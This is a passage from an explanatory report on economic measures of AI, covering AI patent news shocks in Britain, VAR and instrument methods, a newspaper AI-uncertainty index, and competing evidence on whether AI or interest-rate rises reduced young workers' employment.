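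A single AI factor would also mix AI capability with construction. Ballot measures like those of November 2026 could slow construction and lower the factor without making any AI model worse. A third factor could separate the two, with time horizons and computing costs loading only on capability.

### Existing indexes of AI activity

Several published measures come close to an index of AI activity. One is the weekly factor built from OpenRouter's data, but its published tests concern share returns, so they give little evidence on how accurately it tracks AI use in the economy. Another is the Anthropic Economic Index, cited by Soto and colleagues, which matches use of Claude to tasks in different jobs. In its data, use was concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. Because the index covers one company's customers, it could show a fall in AI use when people had only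 switched to another company's model.

Soto and colleagues suggest that their estimate of AI's contribution to GDP growth could serve as a proxy for the AI build-out. The estimate is a poor measure of capability, since it fell during 2025 while METR's time horizons lengthened. They rely on the Census Bureau's survey to measure firms' use of AI, which shows adoption rising and larger firms generally using AI more. They warn that surveys with different methods can reach different conclusions.

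### Short histories, revisions and changing loadings

The Atlanta Fed has archived GDPNow's real-time forecasts since August 2011, so anyone can check its record. The AI series are much shorter. The Census Bureau's survey has asked about AI only since September 2023, which gives about a dozen quarters. If the noise in a series is as variable as the factor, the standard error of a loading estimated from 12 quarters is 1 ÷ √12 = 0.29. An estimate of 0.5 would then be compatible with a true loading anywhere from about 0 to 1.1. An analyst can add prior assumptions about the loadings, but the result will then depend heavily on them.

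Revised data make a nowcast look better in tests than it would have been in use. A model fitted to today's data for early 2025 uses growth of +0.1 percent, a figure that was not available until more than a year later. A fair test uses only the figures available when each estimate would have been made. METR's time horizons also change after the fact, because METR updates its set of tasks.

Loadings also change as AI spreads. Restaurants may start to depend on AI through automated ordering, or because people who own AI shares eat out more when those shares rise. Their γ would then no longer be zero, and a model that still assumes it is zero would count some AI activity as general growth. Since January 2023, GDPNow has given recent quarters more weight in the equations that combine its forecasts. This helps a model adapt to such changes, but it also bases each estimate on less data.

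For AI, this problem could matter most in software. In the slides, Higgins rates the monthly data behind investment in software and research as a poor match for the official component, and lists employment in related industries as the main source. BEA based its own first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 largely on a judgmental trend and employment data. Suppose AI lets software companies produce 10 percent more per employee while they cut staff by 2 percent. Output would rise by about 8 percent (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078), but an early estimate that follows employment would show a 2 percent fall.

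## AI patents as a measure of technology news in Britain

In *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025) count AI inventions in British patent records and estimate how the economy moved after unexpected increases in their number. They call these increases AI news shocks because patent applications contain information about technology that may raise productivity later. Their method starts from the technology, whereas a nowcast works back from economic data towards a cause. It also comes closer to measuring the technology than share prices do, because a failed bond sale or an accounting scandal can move share prices but produces no patents.

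### Counting AI patents

Evgenidis and Fasianos collected 542,977 patents filed in the UK between 1982 and 2022. They dated each patent by when it was filed because patent offices can take years to grant one. They labelled 1,165 documents by hand and classed 550 as AI because the central invention used at least one of eight techniques, such as machine learning, speech recognition or computer vision.

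A program called a naive Bayes classifier then learned from three-quarters of these labels. It compares how often each word appears in AI patents and in other patents, then multiplies the ratios. Suppose "neural" is 12 times as common in AI patents as in others, and "valve" is a third as common. If AI and other patents are equally common, a patent containing both words has odds of 12 × ⅓ = 4 to 1 of being about AI.

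On the 291 documents held back for testing, the program recognised 127 of the 150 AI patents but also labelled 33 of the 141 others as AI. False alarms matter more in the full collection, where most patents are not about AI. If 100 of every 1,000 patents were about AI, a program with these error rates would correctly label 85 of them and wrongly label 211 others as AI. The real false-alarm rate must be lower, since the published AI share was only a little over 10 percent in 2003, but the test cannot show how much lower. The totals are also hard to reconcile, because the program found about 190,000 AI patents, or 35 percent of the collection, yet the published share only approaches 30 percent in 2022, after decades at much lower levels.

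### Vector autoregressions and impulse responses

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a set of regressions, one per series, in which each series depends on the past values of all of them. Here is an invented one with two series, both in percentage deviations from trend:

**output = 0.5 × last quarter's output + 0.1 × last quarter's share prices + surprise**

**share prices = 0.5 × last quarter's output + 0.7 × last quarter's share prices + surprise**

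An impulse response is the path each series follows after a single shock, if no other surprises arrive. Suppose AI news immediately raises share prices by 1 percent and output by 0.1 percent. The equations give the rest:

| Quarter | Output | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 1.00 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

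Output keeps rising after the news because higher share prices feed into it a quarter later.

The British VAR covers nine series, including output, total factor productivity (TFP), unemployment, wages and share prices. It uses data from 1971 to 2022 and includes four quarters of past values. The regressions show how the effects of a shock develop after the first quarter. Each quarter's surprises mix AI news with strikes, oil prices and interest-rate decisions, so the analyst needs another way to find the immediate effect of AI news alone.

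### What an instrument must satisfy

An instrument is an outside variable that picks out one shock from the mixture. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Relevance:** the instrument moves with the AI news shock.
- **Exogeneity:** the instrument is unrelated to every other shock.

If both hold, interest-rate surprises are as common when the instrument is high as when it is low, so they average out. Suppose that when the instrument is one unit higher, the surprise in share prices averages 0.5 percent higher and the surprise in output 0.05 percent higher. AI news then moves output a tenth as much as it moves share prices, which gives the first row of the table.

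A raw count of patents would fail the exogeneity condition, because firms may file more when they expect a boom. Evgenidis and Fasianos therefore fitted:

**growth in AI patents = effect of its last four quarters + effect of Bank of England forecasts + remainder**

The forecasts cover output growth and inflation one, four and eight quarters ahead. The instrument is the part of AI patent growth that the equation does not predict. If AI patents grew by 12 percent in a quarter and the equation predicted 8 percent, the instrument for that quarter is +4. It runs from late 1997, when the Bank's growth forecasts begin, to the end of 2022.

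The evidence for both conditions is weaker than it appears. Evgenidis and Fasianos show that the instrument is unrelated to the Bank's forecasts, but this is true by construction, because the instrument is the remainder from a regression on those forecasts. They argue for relevance by showing that the forecasts help predict patents. That is a good reason to remove the forecasts' influence, but relevance depends on how strongly the remainder correlates with the VAR's surprises.

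Evgenidis and Fasianos also treat the filing date as the moment the public learns of an invention, but patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. Investors could react in the filing quarter only if they heard about the invention some other way.

### The estimated effects

The table shows what followed an AI news shock of one standard deviation, which is a typical size for the period.

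| Series | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | Up by as much as 0.15% | Within three months, then settles at a smaller gain |
| Output | Up 0.3% at the peak | After about six quarters |
| Consumption | Up 0.3% at the peak | After about six quarters |
| Investment | Up 0.6% at the peak | After about six quarters |
| Unemployment | Down | Lowest after about eight quarters |
| Hours worked | Up | Clearest after two years, then fades |
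| Real wages | Up | At once, and lasting |
| Share prices | Up | At once |
| Inflation | No clear change | |

The published ranges around these estimates are 68 percent intervals, or roughly one standard error on either side, so they are much narrower than the usual 95 percent intervals.

After six years, AI news accounts for about 16 percent of the unexpected movement in output, 14 percent in investment and 7 percent in TFP. These are surprisingly large shares for a period when few firms used AI. A later summary, *AI News Shocks, Patents and the Macroeconomy* (2025), concludes that the benefits of adopting AI outweigh the jobs it displaces in the short and medium term. But the series counts inventions, and the study has no data on which firms adopted them.

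### AI news or a general wave of invention

The most revealing check adds patents unrelated to AI to the equation for the instrument. AI patents grew 0.94 percentage points faster for each extra point of growth in other patents, so the original instrument contained much of the general rise and fall in patenting. With that general movement removed, TFP still rises after AI news, but output, consumption, wages and hours fall before they recover, and unemployment stays flat at first.

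Evgenidis and Fasianos suggest that firms reorganise and delay hiring before the gains arrive. Another explanation is that the early gains in the main estimate came partly from conditions that favoured invention in general. Patents that the classifier wrongly labels as AI would add to this problem by making the AI series behave more like the series for all patents.

Other checks give similar results. Weighting patents by how often later patents cite them makes most effects smaller. In data ending before the 2008 financial crisis, output and investment barely respond at first, and consumption and wages fall. The early rise in TFP is more robust, and it also appears in a series adjusted for how intensively firms use workers and machines. TFP does not change significantly for a year after news about patents unrelated to AI. Evgenidis and Fasianos attribute the difference between AI and other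 patents to software, which firms can install faster than new machinery.

The economic effects appear more slowly in US patent data. *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation* (Gazzani and Natoli, 2024) scores the AI content of US patents filed between 1980 and 2019. Industrial production, employment and wages did not rise until about two years after a shift towards AI. The index is also correlated with TFP and with the total number of patents, a weakness it shares with the British series.

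*Becoming Green* (Jaulín and Ramos, 2025) splits news from green patents into a part shared with all technology and a part specific to green inventions. The shared part looked like ordinary good news about productivity. The specific part raised inflation and lowered share prices, perhaps because investors expected stricter environmental rules. The same split for AI patents would show whether any AI-specific news remains after removing the part shared with all technology.

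### News inferred from later productivity

Economists can also look for technology news without measuring technology directly. In *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025) define the news shock as the one that best explains later movements in TFP. They fitted a VAR to ten US series from 1984 to 2019, then searched for the combination of surprises in those series that explains the largest share of the movement in TFP over the following ten years.

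After this shock, TFP barely moves for two to three years and peaks after about ten years. Output, consumption, investment, employment and share prices rise almost immediately, because households who expect to be richer spend more now and firms invest to meet the demand.

The method does not need a patent classifier, but it needs years of later productivity data. A full ten-year record after ChatGPT's release will not exist until the end of 2032. Until then, a boom based on sound expectations about AI looks the same as one based on cheap credit. The shock could also be news about any technology. Görtz and colleagues call their exercise a thought experiment about AI and do not estimate the size of its effect.

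The two designs therefore imply different delays before AI raises productivity. If the gains arrive within three months, as in Britain, weak productivity figures four years after ChatGPT count against AI's economic value. Under the Richmond pattern, the gains would only recently have begun to appear. The Richmond timing is better supported because it resembles earlier findings about technology in general, but it assumes that AI will spread like earlier technologies.

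### A newspaper index of AI uncertainty

Newspapers appear daily, so they avoid the delays in patent and productivity data. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built a monthly index of AI uncertainty from 20 news outlets in the United States, Britain and the euro area. An article counts if it contains at least one word about AI, one about the economy and one about uncertainty, such as "risk" or "unpredictable". Reyes divides each outlet's count of such articles by its total output, adjusts for how much that share usually varies, and averages across outlets.

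The index rose around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. It hardly moved during the pandemic in 2020, when other measures of uncertainty jumped. Its correlation is −0.1 with the VIX, −0.2 with an index of uncertainty in economic forecasts and 0.2 with an index of uncertainty about economic policy. Those three measures have correlations of at least 0.4 with one another.

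These low correlations show that the index measures something other than general economic fear. It mostly measures the amount of AI coverage. Reyes built a second index that doesn't require articles to include a word about uncertainty, and it explains 99 percent of the variation in the first, probably because almost any business article about AI mentions a risk.

To isolate uncertainty, Reyes used the remaining 1 percent as an instrument in a VAR of US data from 2016 to April 2025. The estimated effect on share prices depends heavily on this choice:

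| Instrument | Immediate effect on share prices |
|---|---|
| Months when the index was in its top 5 percent | +0.6% |
| Uncertainty coverage beyond that predicted by all AI coverage | −1.1% |
| The same, only in months with a dated AI event | −0.3% |

The last row comes from an August 2026 update, *Uncertainty*, in which wages fall by about 0.1 percent and stay lower, and hours fall by nearly 0.2 percent for about ten months. Employment and industrial production hardly change. Reyes suggests that workers bargain less hard when they cannot tell which skills will keep their value. The idea is plausible, but the estimates depend on a small share of newspaper coverage and a short sample of 112 months.

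### Using these measures today

The British data end a month after ChatGPT's release. In the hand-labelled sample, about half of the AI patents concerned computer vision, 35 percent speech recognition and 16 percent language processing. The estimates therefore describe an earlier kind of AI, and applying them to today's agents assumes that a new patent in 2005 and a new model in 2026 affect the economy in the same way.

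Patents also miss much of what AI laboratories do. Evgenidis and Fasianos acknowledge that firms keep some inventions secret, and argue that these are not public news. A forecaster of AI progress still needs to know about them, since a laboratory can improve a model through better data, more computing power or an unpublished training method. Patent applications are also published with a delay, so in December 2026 an analyst can see a full record only up to about the middle of 2025, when METR's longest measured time horizon was around two hours. Citation counts take even longer to become useful, because a new patent has had no time to collect citations.

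Press attention responds quickly to AI progress, but it responds just as readily to shocks in the AI sector. Reyes's list of AI events includes some that made AI neither better nor worse, such as export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, a data breach at OpenAI and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to ordinary security software crashed computers around the world.

Model release dates, which researchers have used to study Treasury yields, are timely and closer to the technology. A forecaster could also use the gap between each new METR result and its trend as the instrument. But only 17 quarters have passed since ChatGPT appeared, counting the quarter of its release, and each equation in the British VAR has 37 coefficients (nine series times four quarterly lags, plus a constant). The forecaster could estimate those coefficients on decades of data and use the recent quarters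 only for the immediate effects, much as Evgenidis and Fasianos combined a long VAR with a shorter instrument. Even then, with 17 quarters, the instrument's correlation with the VAR's surprises would have to be about 0.5 (2 ÷ √17) to be distinguishable from chance.

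## Young workers, AI and the rise in interest rates

The British patent study ends a month after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot measure generative AI's effect on jobs. Economists studying later years have found the clearest signs of trouble among the youngest workers. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from a 54-year low of 5.5 percent in the spring of 2023 to 8.2 percent in December 2025. Two possible causes began in 2022. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March, eventually by more than 5 percentage points, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

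### The payroll evidence

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25, at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021. The government's household survey reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

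They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up, much as Eisfeldt and colleagues scored firms, and sorted the occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service agents are among the most exposed, and nursing aides among the least. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent.

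A firm that employs many young programmers might have shrunk for reasons unrelated to AI. To remove such effects, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed workers inside the same firm, separately for each age band:

**log of employment = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + γ**

The firm-and-group effect allows for a firm that always employs more programmers than cleaners. The firm-and-month effect removes anything that changes employment in all five exposure groups by the same proportion. The coefficient γ is then the change in a group's employment since October 2022 relative to the least exposed group.

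Suppose a bank employs 100 young people in the jobs most exposed to AI and 50 in the least exposed. Three years later it employs 72 and 45. The least exposed group has shrunk to 90 percent of its original size because the bank has cut young staff generally. The most exposed group has shrunk to 72 percent. Since 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80, employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen 20 percent relative to employment in the least exposed.

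Across the firms in the sample, γ was −0.15 for workers aged 22 to 25 and close to zero for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a 16 percent relative decline. That figure appears to be e^0.15 − 1, the amount by which the least exposed group outgrew the most exposed. The decline in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed is 1 − e^−0.15, or about 14 percent.

### Difference-in-differences

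The method behind this estimate is difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the change in the group that the cause touches and subtracts the change in a group that it does not touch:

**estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)**

Here is an invented example, with the number of young workers in thousands.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
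| Exposed occupations | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Unexposed occupations | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Difference | | | −10 |

AI is estimated to have reduced employment in the exposed occupations by 10,000 jobs. This estimate is correct only if employment in the exposed and comparison groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

Now suppose that both groups would have grown by 8 in a calm economy, but interest rates rose. The rise cost the unexposed occupations 4 and the exposed occupations 10, because more exposed workers are in industries that depend on cheap credit. AI cost the exposed occupations another 4. The unexposed group ends at 100 + 8 − 4 = 104 and the exposed group at 100 + 8 − 10 − 4 = 94, exactly as in the table. The true effect of AI is −4, and the other −6 comes from the exposed group's greater sensitivity to interest rates:

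**estimated effect = effect of AI + (effect of rates on exposed − effect of rates on unexposed)**

A shock that affects both groups equally cancels out of the comparison. Analysts usually test parallel trends by checking whether the two groups moved together before the event, but this check cannot detect a second shock that arrives at about the same time.

### The reply from Google's economists

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rise in interest rates was such a shock. They base this on 238 million US job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Both work on Google's economics team, Curto Millet as chief economist, and Google has an interest in the answer.

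Job ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as the Fed began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades. They fell sharply for the rest of the year. A fall in hiring would reduce employment some months later, as people left and firms did not replace them. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

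They also explain why exposed occupations might be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Job ads also fell further for exposed occupations than for less exposed ones in the hiring slump of early 2020, which serves as a placebo date.

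A hiring freeze can also seem to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. The 22-to-25 age band loses a quarter of its members, while each older band is refilled by workers from the band below. This explains the age pattern well, but if all occupations froze hiring, there would be no gap between those exposed to AI and those not exposed. Something must still explain why hiring fell further in exposed jobs, and AI is one candidate.

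### The answer on interest rates and timing

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. They found that occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations at the median sensitivity, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both halves.

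The sensitivity estimates come from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that easily automated jobs are hurt more when rates rise. Both readings can be right, since the jobs that older machines could automate differ from those that chatbots can help with. However, the estimates are coarse and cover workers of all ages, so young workers could be especially sensitive to rates without the estimates showing it.

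Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the argument about timing. In their within-firm comparison, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. That comparison is the better guide to AI's effect, but it can overstate or understate that effect. If higher rates make a firm cancel software projects but keep its cleaners, the estimate still includes the effect of rates. The firm-and-month effect can also remove a real effect of AI, as when a call-centre company loses customers to AI and the whole company shrinks.

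Official data give some support to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, which could account for at most a quarter of the relative fall. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

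The gap in young people's employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI has kept growing since interest rates peaked in 2023. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the August 2026 revision of the payroll study, compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the first group and grew by about 10 percent in the second. Relative to the second group, employment in the first therefore fell by about 19 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent a year earlier.

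The same summary lists reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the within-firm estimates now depend more on the choice of specification. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

### The Swedish timing test

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this interval to separate the two causes. They counted 4.6 million job ads from Sweden's largest recruitment site, from January 2020 to February 2026, and fitted:

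**log job ads = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022) + error**

The occupation effect accounts for some occupations always having more ads than others, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all occupations. β₁ is the extra change in ads for the most exposed quarter of occupations after the rate rise, and β₂ is any further change after ChatGPT.

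| Period | Gap in logs | Ads for exposed occupations, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2022 | −0.127 | 12% lower |
| From December 2022 | −0.127 − 0.062 = −0.189 | 17% lower |

About two-thirds of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and the further change of −0.062 is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This favours interest rates, though not conclusively. Rates kept rising until September 2023, so β₂ may also include delayed effects of monetary policy. But with the American exposure score used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, more of the decline falls in the ChatGPT period. Lodefalk and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.04) between an occupation's exposure to AI and its sensitivity to monetary policy. They take this as a sign that the two channels are distinct, but it does not explain why exposed occupations lost more ads when rates rose. Part of β₁ may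 come from something else that changed in the spring of 2022, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

The employment data support the opposite conclusion. Lodefalk and colleagues used monthly tax records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones. The fall was 4.9 percent for ages 26 to 30, and employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 percent.

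Parallel trends did not hold for any age group in the years before ChatGPT. The average effect since ChatGPT is only 1 percent, about the size of the earlier fluctuations. Two details make the later fall more convincing. Young workers in exposed jobs were gaining ground before ChatGPT, so extending that trend would make the fall larger. And when Lodefalk and colleagues treated July 2022 as the date AI arrived, the estimates stayed flat through 2023 and dropped steeply only in 2024 and 2025. The Riksbank began cutting rates in May 2024, so the earlier rise in rates could explain that drop only after a long delay.

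Neighbouring countries do not show the same pattern. Researchers in Finland used the same design and found no effect on young workers. In Denmark, young people's employment also fell, but no more at workplaces that had adopted AI than at others.

### Two estimates from the Federal Reserve

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, also uses Lightcast's job ads. It measures exposure with a score from Anthropic that gives weight to tasks people already use its model Claude for, especially when Claude does the whole task. The gap in ads between more and less exposed occupations began to open before 2022, showed no clear break afterwards and stopped growing after 2023. If AI had cut hiring, the gap should have been near zero before ChatGPT and opened after its release. Within the exposed occupations, ads for junior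 and senior posts moved broadly together. The economists concluded that AI might contribute to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main cause. Their result supports the finding by Google's economists, who used a different measure of exposure, that the gap began to open early.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) seems to give AI a much larger role. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who were employed fell by 2.24 percentage points. Rising demand for AI jobs accounted for about 1 point, or 45 percent, of the fall. The general decline in job openings accounted for more, and other factors partly offset these two effects.

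The estimate relates young people's employment to conditions that vary by state and month. It counts a job ad as an "AI job" if the ad asks for skills such as machine learning or generative AI. The paper suggests that such requirements shut out beginners. The measure doesn't record whether firms used AI to replace anyone, and states where AI ads multiplied may have differed in other ways.

The results for recent college graduates are a reason to treat the percentage cautiously. Their employment rate fell by 3.23 points, and the model attributes 0.79 points of that to AI jobs. It also implies that the contraction of manufacturing raised their employment rate by 2.22 points, which is hard to believe. All five factors together predict a fall of only 1.06 points, about a third of the actual fall.

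### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Outcome | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs held at ages 22–25, inside firms | Tasks a model could speed up | 16% relative decline by September 2025 |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Job ads | Swedish exposure index | Most of the gap opened before ChatGPT |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Jobs held at ages 22–25, inside employers | Swedish exposure index | 5.5% relative decline by early 2025 |
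| Liberty Street Economics | Job ads | Tasks people use Claude for | No distinct effect of AI |
| St. Louis Fed | Share of ages 18–24 in work | Ads asking for AI skills | 45% of the decline |

Studies of job ads find little effect of AI, while studies of young people's employment find more. An employer can post as many ads as before but hire more experienced applicants. The two kinds of data also disagreed during the pandemic. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that ads for jobs exposed to AI fell further than ads for other jobs, but young workers in less exposed occupations lost far more jobs. A comparison that starts in those years makes the recovery of less exposed occupations look like a decline in more exposed ones.

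The percentages also measure different things. The 16 percent comes from comparing two groups of young workers, and a gap between them could open even if total youth employment were rising. The 45 percent is a share of a national decline since April 2023, when most of the Fed's rate rises had already happened. It would be a mistake to average them or to conclude that one refutes the other.

The evidence favours interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as the main causes of the fall in 2022 and 2023. AI is a more likely cause of the widening since 2024, because that widening appears within firms in both the United States and Sweden and continued after rates peaked. AI's role is still uncertain, however. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer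 of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

### The same comparison in earlier recessions

Today's AI exposure scores should not predict job losses in years without generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026) checked this in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, using official data on industries in 21 states. Their triple difference compares the exposed-unexposed gap among young workers with the same gap among older workers. The table shows changes in log employment from 2021–22 to the end of 2025.

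| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| Ages 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.047 |
| Triple difference | | | −0.178 |

The +0.070 follows from the other published figures. The older workers serve as a second comparison group, so a shock that affects exposed industries equally at all ages cancels out.

The triple difference was −0.168 after the 2001 recession and −0.193 after the 2008–09 recession. Young workers in these industries therefore lost about as much ground then as they have now, and chatbots were not the cause. A triple difference of this size can come from an ordinary slump in hiring. The placebo test does not rule out AI as a cause of the recent decline, however, because the United States had no recession between 2023 and 2025 and the recent figure is unusual for a period without one. Exposed industries also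 shed older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas older workers' employment in these industries has held up this time.

### Progress or adoption

Even if AI caused all of the growth in the shortfall since 2024, the shortfall would mostly measure adoption rather than AI progress. Only 12 percent of large businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the third quarter of 2025, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet. If models stopped improving, the remaining firms could still adopt them and cut junior hiring for years. In the eleven months to June 2026, the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent, while the length of the tasks that models could finish grew about eightfold, going by the rate METR reports.

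Expectations about AI can also reduce hiring. Axios quotes a Federal Reserve report that a firm in the Boston region paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. Such a pause can keep young applicants out of jobs before the firm has adopted any AI.

AI progress need not reduce employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers. The value of *a* in the measurement equation therefore depends on how firms use a better model, as it did with computers and pay.

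*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* comes closest to linking jobs to AI progress, because it measures exposure in each quarter instead of using a fixed score. Its estimates for young workers turn negative once generative AI reaches the workplace, and are largest in periods ending in 2026. Firms also adopted more AI over those quarters, so the estimates still mix the effects of adoption and progress. Records of when each firm adopted AI would help to separate them. If firms that adopted it in 2023 cut junior hiring only once, the cause was adoption. Further cuts after each better model would be some evidence that progress had an effect.
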